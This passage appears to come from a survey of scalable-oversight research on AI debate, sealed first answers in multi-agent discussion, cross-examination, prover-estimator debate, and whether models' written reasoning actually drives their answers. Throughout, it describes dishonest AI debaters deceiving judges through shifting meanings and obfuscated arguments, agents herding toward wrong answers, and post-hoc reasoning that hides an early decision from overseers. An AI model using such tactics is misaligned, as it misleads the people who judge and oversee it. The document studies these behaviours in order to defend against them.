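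Their alternative, the "agent score difference", measures how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. They run each method twice, once with the AI defending the right answer and once with it defending the wrong one. In their example, the judge gives the truthful AI's answer a probability of 0.8 and the lying AI's answer 0.6. The difference is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. A difference of zero would mean that the AI does as well by lying as by telling the truth.

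The experiment used a version based on squared errors, with a maximum score of 2. Sequential debates scored 1.39 with two turns and 1.37 with four, while simultaneous debates scored 1.38 and 1.42 respectively. The judge scored 1.24 without help. The experiment used only 100 school maths problems and one judge model, GPT-4o mini, so gaps of a few hundredths mean little.

These results fit the digit game, where the order of play mattered much less once the liar had committed. But speaking order may have mattered little in the debates because the debaters hardly used the chance to answer each other. Kenton and colleagues also cut their debates from three rounds to one without a significant effect, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that the number of turns made no difference. A more skilled debater might exploit the chance to speak second.

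The benchmark also suggests that fixing only the answer may not be enough. An AI that made a single argument to the judge scored 1.23, but in consultancy, where the judge could question it, the score fell to between 0.28 and 0.37. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that the exchange made the judge easier to manipulate. One possible reason is that the consultant had to keep its answer but could choose its reasons after hearing each question.

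The same benchmark could test the commitment rule directly. A researcher could run each debate once with the usual fixed answers and once with permission to switch, then compare how much telling the truth helps a debater in each version. The version with switching would have to include honest debaters who begin with a mistake, a possibility whose absence was the digit game's main omission.

### Debates with human and AI judges

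A larger study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026), measured whether debates with fixed answers change what judges believe. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten little-known developments in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, speaking simultaneously for three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers chose simultaneous turns because earlier evidence suggested that judges may favour whoever speaks second.

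Besides committing to an answer, each debater had to stay consistent with a broader position on the topic, so that the two couldn't use ambiguous wording to drift towards the same view. No group of judges saw debates without these restrictions.

The study divided 507 people among several procedures, and about half of them started with a false belief about their topic. Participants chose a statement and gave their confidence, read a debate or questioned a consultant, then chose again. Among those who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among those who questioned a consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

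Everyone recorded a first answer, as in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, so the study can't show whether recording one made people slower to change their minds.

The AI judges benefited much less consistently. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Fixing the debaters' answers does not help a judge that can't follow the arguments, as with Gemma 3 4B, a small open model that fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

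### Sealed answers in group discussion

Many systems now have several models answer a question, read each other's answers and answer again. This is meant to help them catch each other's mistakes, but they may also conform, adopting the group's view whether or not it is right. One remedy is to have each model commit to a first answer that stays hidden until all the models have answered.

Without that step, a few early choices can steer the whole group. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had populations of agents recommend songs from a list of 48 new songs, judging by titles and lyrics. For each of 13 models, one population chose independently, and 16 others saw how many recommendations each song had already received. When the list also put the most recommended songs at the top, the first 30 agents' choices predicted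 later popularity better than the songs' independent appeal did, for all 13 models. Populations of the same model ended up with different favourites, whereas random halves of the independent population produced nearly the same ranking.

*Beyond the Strongest LLM* (2025) compares hidden and visible votes more directly. Models including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok-4 voted on each other's answers to difficult science questions. The answer that got the first vote won 54.1% of the time when the votes were hidden, and 67.8% when the models could see earlier votes. Hiding votes until everyone has voted prevents this kind of herding, but it can't help if the models all start with the same mistake.

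A sealed first answer offers much weaker protection once discussion starts. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) had 25 agents, built on small open models, discuss contested topics for ten rounds. Each agent wrote down its view before seeing any others. The researchers also ran the same agents alone, because a model's views can drift even without discussion. The groups ended up with less variety of opinion than the agents run alone in 98 of 108 comparisons. In 53 runs, every agent that still held a position was on the same side.

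In these discussions, an agent saw only the latest text from itself and its neighbours, so it soon could no longer see its original statement. One remedy had each agent write a private reply as well as a public one in every round, and told it to rely more on its own view when several neighbours seemed to be following the crowd. This remedy and two others preserved more variety in most runs, but mostly by delaying its loss by about one round.

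### Keeping the first answer in view

Whether a model can still see its first answer affects how often it switches to a wrong one. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) gave four open models factual questions that they could answer correctly alone. Three scripted "peers" then gave the same wrong answer, and the model had to answer again. In some runs it could see its first answer. In others, Ni and Zou replaced that answer with the words "(answer submitted)" or left out the first round. The table shows how often each model adopted the peers' wrong answer.

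| Model | First answer visible | First answer hidden | No first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 62% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 77% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 60% |

Three of the four models gave in somewhat or much less often when they could see their submitted answer, but the fourth, Llama, gave in more often. Telling the models only that they had submitted an answer gave no consistent protection, which makes sense because their only memory of the answer is the text in front of them. Ni and Zou treat these comparisons as exploratory, and Llama also received the conversation in a different format.

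A designer who seals first answers should therefore hide them from the other models but not from the model that wrote them. Sealed answers also help the overseer notice dissent. Ni and Zou examined the models' activations and found that some models that changed their answers to match the others still represented an unstated fact behind their original answer, such as the country when the question asked for its capital. An overseer who sees only the final answers would think the models fully agreed. The sealed answers would show which models had changed their answers, without the overseer having to inspect activations.

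All the first answers in that experiment were correct, so keeping them was always right. Ordinarily, some first answers will be wrong. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then showed them advice that supposedly came from another model. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first choice was hidden from it, but only 13.1% of the time when the choice was visible. Some of the changes in the hidden condition were random variation between two attempts. When its choice was visible and it received no advice, the model never changed its answer, even though about a quarter of those answers were wrong.

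Judging a remedy for conformity therefore requires counting the good corrections it prevents. Hussain and Nielbo (2026) did this for 23 open models in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*. Each model first answered alone. If it was right, the researchers told it that its peers all agreed on a wrong answer, and if it was wrong, that its peers all agreed on the right one. The wrong consensus overturned 22.8% of correct answers on a broad test of academic knowledge and 71.0% on short factual questions without answer choices.

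Every instruction that helped the models resist peers who were wrong also made them less willing to accept correction from peers who were right. On the academic test, the strongest published method, which asked the model to reflect, preserved 7.9 more correct answers per hundred but led to 15.3 fewer corrections per hundred wrong answers.

Hussain and Nielbo designed another instruction to avoid this trade-off. It told the model to judge the question on its merits and change its answer only for a reason it could name. This is close to a recorded commitment, but it did no better than the other instructions. Nobody checked the reasons, and the model had to give its new answer without working through the question. When models could reason step by step before answering again, they improved by 7.2 points at resisting wrong peers and 9.6 at accepting right ones in the academic test subjects where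 they could work out the answer themselves. The gain didn't extend to harder science questions or factual recall, where they often couldn't.

An overseer may do better by counting the sealed answers than by letting the models discuss them. Carro and colleagues compared these options using panels of judges who had each read a debate and answered separately. Majority votes among human judges were right 62.5% of the time, and votes weighted by confidence were right 65.3% of the time. Among the people who then discussed the debate in groups, individual accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after.

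Discussion did more harm when three Claude Sonnet 4 judges had to reach a consensus, lowering their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. A judge that disagreed with the other two changed its answer 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for judges in the majority. When the judges did not have to agree, lone dissenters still changed their answers more often than judges in the majority, and dissenters who were right did so more often (25.8%) than those who were wrong (17.7%).

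In panels of seven judges with different models and personas, however, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Judges in the minority gave in to the majority more often when they were wrong (27.8%) than when they were right (11.1%). The overseer should count the sealed answers and skip the discussion when the judges are copies of one model. Discussion can be worthwhile with a mixed panel, as long as the overseer keeps the sealed answers and checks who changed sides and why.

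## Committing debaters to a whole argument

A debater that has committed to an answer can still change its argument for that answer. Researchers at OpenAI ran into this problem in the second half of 2019, when they had people debate physics questions as stand-ins for advanced AI systems (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, *Writeup*). Two debaters who understood the question argued before a judge who found it confusing. One argued honestly for the right answer, and the other argued for a clearly worse one. A typical question was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

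Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even when smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. In theory, the honest debater wins by steering the debate to the flaw in the other side's case, but in practice the dishonest debater could ignore questions, answer different ones, or complain that they were unclear. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the iceberg's density varied from place to place. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a new question to gain time and take control of the debate.

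The team tried several remedies, including making debaters commit to specific claims. Under the rules they eventually preferred, both debaters simultaneously support their positions with two to four subclaims, in no more than 250 characters. Each may then object to subclaims made by the other, who must concede or challenge each objection. One challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

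A debater can't ignore a question under these rules, because the whole debate may come to depend on it. But a debater can seldom explain an unfamiliar concept precisely in the 250 characters the tighter formats allowed, so the dishonest debater could keep its wording and change what the words meant.

### Keeping the words and changing the meaning

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the trick with prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The debate narrows to the numbers up to 10, where the dishonest debater claims five primes and the honest one four (2, 3, 5 and 7). To get to five, the dishonest debater can say there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10.

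Both subclaims are true if "between" includes the endpoints, but then the total includes 5 twice. If "between 5 and 10" excludes 5, nothing is counted twice, but the range contains only one prime, 7. The dishonest debater can wait to see which part the honest debater attacks, then adopt the meaning that protects it.

In general, the dishonest debater argues that X is true and that X implies Y, but X is true in one sense and implies Y only in another sense, in which it is false. The honest debater could explain this to the judge, but the explanation uses up scarce characters and is hard to follow. The judge can't just rule against anyone who is ambiguous, because honest debaters are ambiguous too when they have so little space.

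In a less tidy example from physics, a dishonest debater argued that an iceberg floating in a tub sinks deeper once its air escapes, and that this greater displacement makes the tub overflow. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the total amount of displaced water doesn't, so nothing spills. If it means the ice and the air together, greater displacement would make the tub overflow, but the displacement doesn't increase. Because "the iceberg" could mean either, committing to the sentence constrained the debater very little.

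### Putting the question to a copy

Barnes and colleagues' solution was cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater. The opponent can later ask the copy a question, which it answers without having seen anything that happened since. The question and answer are limited to 200 characters each. The exchange takes place outside the debate, so the judge spends no time on it unless the opponent quotes it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the same idea as erasing the opponent's memory of the current debate and asking it to commit to whether a proposition is true.

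In the example with primes, the honest debater asks a copy what "between 5 and 10" means in terms of the symbols <, > and =. The copy doesn't know which subclaim is under attack, so it can't pick the meaning that protects that subclaim. It answers that the range starts above 5 and includes 10. The honest debater attacks the claim that this range contains two primes, and wins. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the addition instead.

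The method also works if the copies disagree. The honest debater can ask the same question about ten times and quote the answer that contradicts what the opponent is saying now. A dishonest debater therefore exposes the flaw in its argument if it sticks to one meaning, and can be shown to have changed its meaning if it doesn't. It might refuse to answer, or reply that the question is badly framed. The honest debater can then rephrase the question. If the opponent later relies on the claim it wouldn't discuss, the honest debater can quote the refusal to the judge.

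People can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues needed a substitute for copies in their human debates. In one version, the debaters discuss beforehand how they would answer questions about their statements. If an answer comes as a surprise, they go back to the relevant round, fix the answer, and replay the debate from there. In another version, which the team had not tested, each debater has a teammate who sees only the earlier part of the debate and answers the same question. These debates therefore provide thin evidence for cross-examination. The team found it promising in several examples but doesn't report success rates with and without it.

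Language models are easy to copy, but their copies might disagree even when the debater is honest. When a model says it has picked a secret word or number, its copies often give different answers about what it picked. An honest debater may likewise never have settled what an ambiguous phrase meant. If its copies give the intended meaning 90% of the time, an opponent that asks ten times and quotes the worst reply will find a contradiction in 65% of cases. Showing the judge all ten replies would make this less misleading. The debater could also write down what it means in a private note when it makes the statement, so that every copy can consult it. Barnes and colleagues' version with teammates allows such notes, which both debaters can read but the judge can't.

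### What cross-examination adds in theory

Computer scientists measure the power of a debate by the hardest problems that a judge with limited time could get right if both debaters played perfectly. For ordinary debate, Irving and colleagues showed that these are the problems in a class called PSPACE. A computer can solve such a problem with a modest amount of memory, though it may take an enormous amount of time. ("Modest" means that the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.)

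Suppose the dishonest debater lies about the result of a computation with about a million steps. The rules require it to state what the computer's memory contained at the start, halfway through, and at the end. If the stated midpoint is wrong, the first half contains an error; otherwise, the second half does. The honest debater, which knows the true contents, challenges the half with the error, and the dishonest debater must then state what the memory contained halfway through it. After 20 halvings, only one step is left for the judge to check.

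This works only if the contents of the memory are short enough to write out in the debate. Otherwise, the dishonest debater can only describe them, and each description fits a vast number of possible contents. Whichever half the honest debater challenges, the dishonest one can then fill in details that make that half correct, which is the trick with "between" on a larger scale.

Cross-examination prevents the dishonest debater from changing its answers depending on which half is in dispute. The honest debater can ask a copy of its opponent from the start of the debate for one bit of the memory at one step, and that copy has no information about which half is in dispute. If the copies' answers are consistent, they work like a huge table that the dishonest debater fixed before the debate began, although nobody writes it out. The table must contain an error, and the honest debater can go directly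 to it. If the dishonest debater departs from the table at the last step to hide the error, its own copies will contradict it. The judge still has to read only a few bits.

With cross-examination, debate can therefore handle the problems in NEXP, where the proof of a "yes" answer can be exponentially long. For a problem stated in 100 bits, the proof might have 2^100 entries. NEXP includes all of PSPACE, and most researchers believe it is larger.

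The result depends on the debaters having unlimited computing power, so that they can find an error anywhere in a table of that size. It also requires the honest debater to know how its opponent's copies will answer. Barnes and colleagues justify this by assuming that the two debaters are copies of each other, so each knows everything the other knows.

They themselves thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method. They also worried that training would be unstable, because a debater does best when its copies agree with one another but its opponent can't predict them. They suspected that the resulting game has no equilibrium, in which case training might never settle. Another concern was the instruction that judges should assume one debater never lies. A judge who follows it may reward complete honesty without rewarding a debater for lying a little less,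 so a model that starts out dishonest would get little help in improving.

### Errors that neither side can find

Cross-examination makes a dishonest debater commit to its whole argument, but the honest debater still has to find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this is often impossible. They described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can build an argument that both sides know is wrong somewhere, but neither can locate the error.

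Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. The honest debater says the number has smaller prime factors, because a reliable test shows that it isn't prime. The dishonest debater picks a number X and replies that there are no prime factors below X and none above it. One of these subclaims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding a factor. If it guesses, the dishonest debater splits the chosen range again.

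Neither debater knows where the dishonest debater's argument fails, so copies of the dishonest debater will all give the same answers when questioned, without resorting to vague wording.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause trouble, since the honest debater could probably persuade the judge that searching for factors is much harder than checking the test. But they worry that the trick works on almost any subject. A debater with a false answer argues for a related subclaim that has about a 50% chance of being true and would help support the answer, then does the same for each new subclaim.

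In formal logic, a dishonest debater can defend a false claim F by picking a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then arguing that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these two subclaims is false. If A is true, it can't imply the false claim F, and if A is false, it implies anything. The debater can split each subclaim in a similar way, giving four subclaims, only one of which is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 subclaims, and still only one is false. The honest debater can say only that each has roughly a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

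An honest argument can look much like an obfuscated one. Barnes and Christiano drew up partial honest arguments for two physics questions, and each had around 30 subclaims when less than half complete. In the smallest subclaims, the largest gap between the two debaters' probabilities was about the gap between 100% and 96%, so the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were using. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors in those arguments.

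They concluded that an overseer can trust an argument only if random checks would expose any flaw in it. The argument must be either short enough to check thoroughly or robust enough to stay correct unless many of its parts are wrong. When debaters have limited computing power, this shrinks the class of problems debate can solve from NEXP to MA, where the whole proof is short enough to write down and a fast checker can test it.

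### Three ways to handle hidden errors

In the comments on the 2020 post, a reader suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments before the debate, in language the judge can understand, and then quote from each other's text. Another person agreed that this would work, but only for arguments short enough to write down, and said it was close to how people would probably run debates in practice. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) develops a method along these lines.

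Two later methods avoid writing out the whole argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* has the critic commit to probabilities, so it doesn't need to know where the error is. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) has a debater lose if a few small errors would make its argument fail. In the table, the prover is the debater that makes the argument, and the critic is its opponent.

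| Method | What the prover commits to | What the critic commits to |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | Every step of the argument | The step it disputes, if any |
| Prover-estimator debate | Its answer, its subclaims, and which of the critic's estimates is wrong and in which direction | A probability for every subclaim |
| Li and colleagues' method | An answer to every subclaim, in an argument that can survive small errors | Nothing, since it picks a subclaim at random |

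### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of an AI that drafts a long legal contract, in which one misplaced comma could cost millions. It is impractical for experts to read every contract closely to produce a single training signal. Under their method, the prover writes out the complete reasoning that would convince a careful human reader, and the critic looks for a bad step. A person then judges only a small, fixed number of steps, however long the contract is.

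Obfuscation fails because the prover must write out the whole argument in advance. A critic that can judge single steps can then check all of it, with about as much effort as the prover needed to write it.

Their basic theorem concerns a task that a fixed set of instructions can complete in T steps. An honest debater can win in time proportional to T log T, only a little more than the task itself takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with T. The theorem assumes that people would always judge the same step the same way, but a further theorem allows their judgements to vary at random.

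Both theorems also assume that the debaters can predict how people will judge a step, and that there is a complete argument that the model can write and people could check. The second assumption fails for much expert knowledge. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justifiably confident in an answer without being able to write an argument, in any reasonable time, that a layperson could verify step by step.

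A judge may need to read very little of an argument to check it. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits a judge has to read when one debater writes out the result of every step in a logical circuit and the other points to a step that doesn't follow. (They also call this cross-examination, although nobody questions a copy of a debater.) For a circuit with about a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which step is in dispute and three more to check it. No method can do much better when the answer depends on each of a million bits of input, because any judge must then read at least about 20 bits. But the analysis assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and one of them still has to write out a million results.

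### Making the critic state probabilities

In prover-estimator debate, the prover states its answer and the critic estimates how likely it is to be true. The prover then breaks the answer into subclaims. The critic must give probabilities for all of them before it knows which one the prover will pursue. The prover picks one and says whether the critic's estimate for it is too high, too low, or about right. In the next round, the prover breaks that subclaim into further subclaims.

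The critic loses reward if its estimates are inconsistent. Suppose it gives a subclaim a 30% chance of being true, and the prover says this is too low. The prover then breaks the subclaim up, and the critic's new estimates imply a 90% chance. The prover earns a reward proportional to the gap of 60 percentage points. If the prover had said the estimate was too high, it would have lost the same amount. In the last round, the overseer's judgement replaces the critic's new estimates.

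Under these rules, the prover gains very little from an obfuscated argument. Suppose it splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The critic gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover has to pick one, and will usually pick a true one, for which the critic's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the error among ten more subclaims in the next round, the critic's estimate will usually be off by one point. The critic doesn't need to find the error as long as its probabilities honestly reflect its uncertainty about where it is.

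An honest prover that knows the answer to every subclaim can pick the critic's estimate furthest from the truth. A critic that has been lying must eventually either start telling the truth, which contradicts its earlier estimates, or face human judgement at the end. Rewards grow each round, so the prover gains more from catching the critic than it lost in earlier rounds.

This protects the honest prover only if its argument is stable. Suppose a true claim depends on 100 subclaims, all true and all necessary. The critic can say that exactly one is false and that it is equally likely to be any of them. The whole claim would then be certainly false, but each subclaim would still have a 99% chance of being true. Each of those estimates is only one percentage point too low, so the honest prover has almost no error to point to.

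The stability condition excludes such arguments. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being answered wrongly, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. A smaller ρ means a more robust argument. The argument from 100 necessary subclaims has a ρ of 100.

The version dated July 23, 2026 corrects this definition. The earlier definition used conditional probabilities (the chance that a subclaim is true given the answers to others), which left an error in the main theorem. The corrected one uses each subclaim's overall probability and has to hold however the errors are related. The two measures give very different results in the example with 100 subclaims. The critic's overall estimate for each subclaim is off by one percentage point, but its estimates imply that if the other 99 are true, the last one is certainly false.

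The theorem makes different assumptions for honest and dishonest provers. To do well against any critic, an honest prover must, on nearly all the questions, be able to answer every subclaim correctly and have a stable argument. A dishonest prover does badly even without these conditions, provided the critic has somewhat more computing power than the prover. A prover that knows the right answer but has only unstable arguments for it loses, so the method sometimes rejects correct answers, though it doesn't reward obfuscation.

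The guarantee against dishonest provers is also an average over many questions, so the judge could still be wrong about a particular one. The number of subclaims per round has to be small, because the critic's work includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten. Finally, the proof shows that a good enough critic exists by constructing it with a procedure that needs the true answers, but training would have to find such a critic without them.

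### Penalizing arguments that depend on small errors

Li and colleagues apply the same notion of stability to the prover directly. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims and commits to an answer for each. Both sides agree beforehand on a rule for combining the answers, such as a majority vote. The critic calculates how easily a few wrong answers could overturn the result, and if they could do so too easily, the prover loses immediately. Otherwise, the critic picks a subclaim at random, with higher odds for those that matter more, and the prover must defend its answer in the next round. After a set number of rounds, a person judges the remaining subclaim.

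Their example is an AI that writes a research paper and claims that a statistical assumption is justified. Suppose everyone agrees that the assumption is justified if most of the correct papers on the subject support it. The prover says that 66 of 99 papers do. If the claim is false, no more than 49 really support it, so the prover must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A critic that knows nothing about the papers can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17/66 chance, slightly more than 1/4, of finding a false subclaim.

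If the prover says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, one false subclaim is enough to overturn the majority. A critic who checks one of the 50 at random has a 1/50 chance of finding it, and would have to check them all to be sure. Li and colleagues' rule lets the critic win without checking any, by pointing out that a single false subclaim would overturn the majority.

The difference grows with every round, because the critic has to pick a false subclaim each time. With a 1/4 chance per round, a critic catches a false claim after three rounds with a probability of at least 1/64. The overseer can improve these odds by repeating the debate. About 190 independent runs give a 95% chance of catching the false claim at least once, and each run needs only one human judgement. Checking the complete argument, in which each claim splits into 99 subclaims at each of three levels,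 would require 970,299 judgements. With a 1/50 chance per round, the probability after three rounds is 1 in 125,000, and the overseer would need about 374,000 runs for the same 95% chance.

If the evidence really is split 50 to 49, an honest prover will lose under this rule even though it is right, unless it finds a more robust argument. Li and colleagues consider this reasonable, because people's judgements of single papers are too unreliable to support a conclusion that depends on every one of them.

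The problem is worst for chains of reasoning, because one wrong step can invalidate the whole chain. In the computation with a million steps, both halves have to be correct each time the debaters split it, so the chance of picking the half with the error may be only 1/2. After 20 splits, the probability of catching a single error is then about one in a million, no better than checking one step at random. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters might have to prove mathematical subclaims in a form that a computer can check, and debate only the rest.

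Li and colleagues' theorem for honest provers assumes that the prover can find a sufficiently stable argument and answer every subclaim in it, and that people can easily verify that correct answers to the subclaims would settle the claim. Under these conditions, an honest prover wins every run, whatever the critic does. The theorem about dishonest provers assumes nothing about how they argue or how much computing power they have. Unlike the guarantee for prover-estimator debate, it holds for each question separately, and the critic can follow the same procedure against every prover.

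They also prove that no method can do much better if it can only ask people for judgements and knows nothing about how people arrive at them. For an argument with a stability of 4 at each of three levels, any method that is right at least 95% of the time needs at least 58 human judgements, so the 190 runs are at most about three times the fewest possible. This lower bound assumes that all the questions at the bottom of the argument are different.

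Both the 1/64 and the 190 also depend on the final human judgement always being right. An honest prover would then never lose, so a single loss in 190 runs would prove that the prover's answer was wrong. But if the judge makes an independent mistake in 1% of runs, an honest prover has an 85% chance of losing at least once. It would lose about two runs on average, compared with about five for a prover whose lie is as hard to catch as the theorem allows. A single loss therefore isn't proof, but the overseer can have several other people recheck the few subclaims on which the prover lost. This will remove careless mistakes, but not a misconception that all the judges share.

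## Choosing whether the answer or the reasoning comes first

An overseer who questions a single model, with no opponent to attack its reasons, has to judge from the text how much weight to give them. The order of the text matters because reasoning can change the answer only if it comes first.

Suppose a model checks whether a loan application meets a bank's rules. The designer can have it answer before or after it gives its reasoning. A third option is a recorded commitment, where the model states a first answer, reasons about it, and then confirms or visibly revises it.

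| Order | What the overseer learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Answer, then reasons | What the model concludes without written reasoning, and the claims it offers in support | Whether reasoning would have changed the answer |
| Reasons, then answer | Reasoning that may have produced the answer | Whether the model favoured that answer from the start |
| First answer, reasons, revision | Whether the answer changed, and the stated reason | Whether seeing the first answer discouraged a change |

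A model can reason first and still make a useful commitment. If the overseer worries that the model will adapt its answer to a later question, the model can reason for as long as it needs and commit to its answer just before it sees that question. Asking for the answer before the reasoning makes sense only if the overseer wants to know the model's initial answer or suspects that reasoning will lead it to a worse one.

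### Models often settle on an answer early

Putting the reasons first helps less if the model has already settled on an answer. Cox and colleagues tested five small models for this, using four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. They recorded each model's activations just before it began to reason, and averaged them separately for the questions it went on to answer "yes" and "no". They used the difference between the two averages to predict its answers to 500 new questions.

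They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that the method ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The scores were above 0.9 for most combinations of model and task, but only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction. Writing out the reasoning also helped most on deduction, where it raised the largest model's accuracy from 65% to 90%. It barely changed accuracy on spotting anachronisms, where prediction was almost perfect. The models seem to have settled on an answer early mainly for questions they could answer without reasoning.

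A model that doesn't need its reasoning to reach an answer can still change that answer when the reasoning points to a different one. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with dots, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they substituted misleading reasoning, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms.

The researchers also pushed the activations towards "yes" or "no" while the models wrote. This changed correct answers more often than random pushes of the same size did. Some models then wrote a false premise that fit the new answer. For example, one model pushed towards "yes" wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the reasoning stayed true but the answer no longer followed from it. The push also acted on the words of the final answer, so part of its effect may have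 bypassed the reasoning. Pushing rarely changed the answer in the one model they tested that had been trained to reason at length.

*Therefore I am. I Think* had more success with two small reasoning models that had to decide whether to use a tool. The researchers could predict the decision before the first word of reasoning with an AUC above 0.9. Pushing the activations at the strongest setting reversed 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test and the direction of the push. When asked to "play baby Shark" with only a volume control available, one model normally replied that it couldn't play music. After a push towards using a tool, it reasoned that the user must want the volume control, and set the volume to 100.

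Reasoning gave that model little protection. The same push made it use a tool in 62% of cases with reasoning on and 29% with reasoning off. An overseer reading the reasoning about the volume control would see a model working out what the user wants, although the experimenters had chosen the conclusion.

### The point after which reasoning changes nothing

Another way to find a settled answer is to interrupt the model. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stopped models after every sentence of reasoning and made them answer immediately. They tested four sizes of Qwen3, and GPT-OSS-20B at two levels of reasoning effort. The table shows how often the answer stayed the same from before the first sentence of reasoning to after the last.

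| Task | Answer never changed |
|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 87–99% |
| Writing a search query | 54–88% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 50–68% |
| Maths problems with a numeric answer | 8–31% |

Averaged over all the tasks, the smallest model changed its answer on 32% of questions and wrote another 760 tokens after its last change. But the 32% figure combines tool choices, which it almost never changed, with maths problems, where it usually changed its answer. Even when the answer stayed the same, the reasoning may have been useful as a check that could have overturned it.

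Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, studied only cases where reasoning clearly helped, leaving out questions that a model answered correctly without it. They looked for the sentence that most increased the model's confidence in its final answer. The largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so models tended to settle on an answer in a single step. That largest increase came only 13–23% of the way through the reasoning for Gemma 4 26B, depending on the task, and 43–68% of the way through for GPT-OSS-20B.

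To test whether the reasoning after the decisive sentence affected the answer, researchers changed numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on competition maths problems. When they altered 20% of the numbers, the model kept its answer in 61% of cases if the changes came before the decisive sentence and 95% if they came after it. With half of the numbers altered, the figures were 27% and 72%.

The comparison isn't quite even, because the model saw only the damaged early reasoning in the first test but could still read the intact early reasoning in the second. The later text also had some effect, since heavy damage to it changed more than a quarter of the answers. Still, the result gives an overseer good reason to discount a model's displays of caution. GPT-OSS-20B often appeared to question or recheck its answer after the decisive sentence, but the rechecking had almost no effect. *First Try Matters*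 (2025) similarly found that the accuracy of a model's final answers depended mostly on the first answer it reached while reasoning. Models also rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones, the opposite of what an overseer would want.

### When reasons are advocacy

Jo calls reasoning that follows a fixed answer "advocacy", because the model argues for a conclusion it didn't derive. Putting the answer first at least lets the overseer know that this may be happening, whereas reasons that come first look like the source of the answer even when the model had already settled on it.

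An overseer without access to a model's activations can test whether its answer depends on its written reasoning by deleting sentences from that reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models and checked whether the answer changed. For OpenAI's o4-mini, 74% to 88% of removals changed the answer on five of the six tasks. For DeepSeek-R1, 91% to 93% of removals did so on school maths. But for GPT-5.4, only 9% of removals changed the answer on school maths and 0.1% on judging whether a review was positive. For Claude Opus 4.6, no more than 15% did on any task.

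These scores are hard to interpret. Kimi-K2.5 got 2% of the maths problems right without reasoning and 96% with it, yet removing a sentence changed its answer only 1% of the time. The model clearly needed to reason, but its reasoning was repetitive enough that losing one sentence rarely mattered. A high score isn't always a good sign. Removing one sentence reversed o4-mini's verdict on a review 88% of the time, which could mean that the model is fragile rather than careful. Basu and Chakraborty also found that the high-scoring models were more prone to sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.

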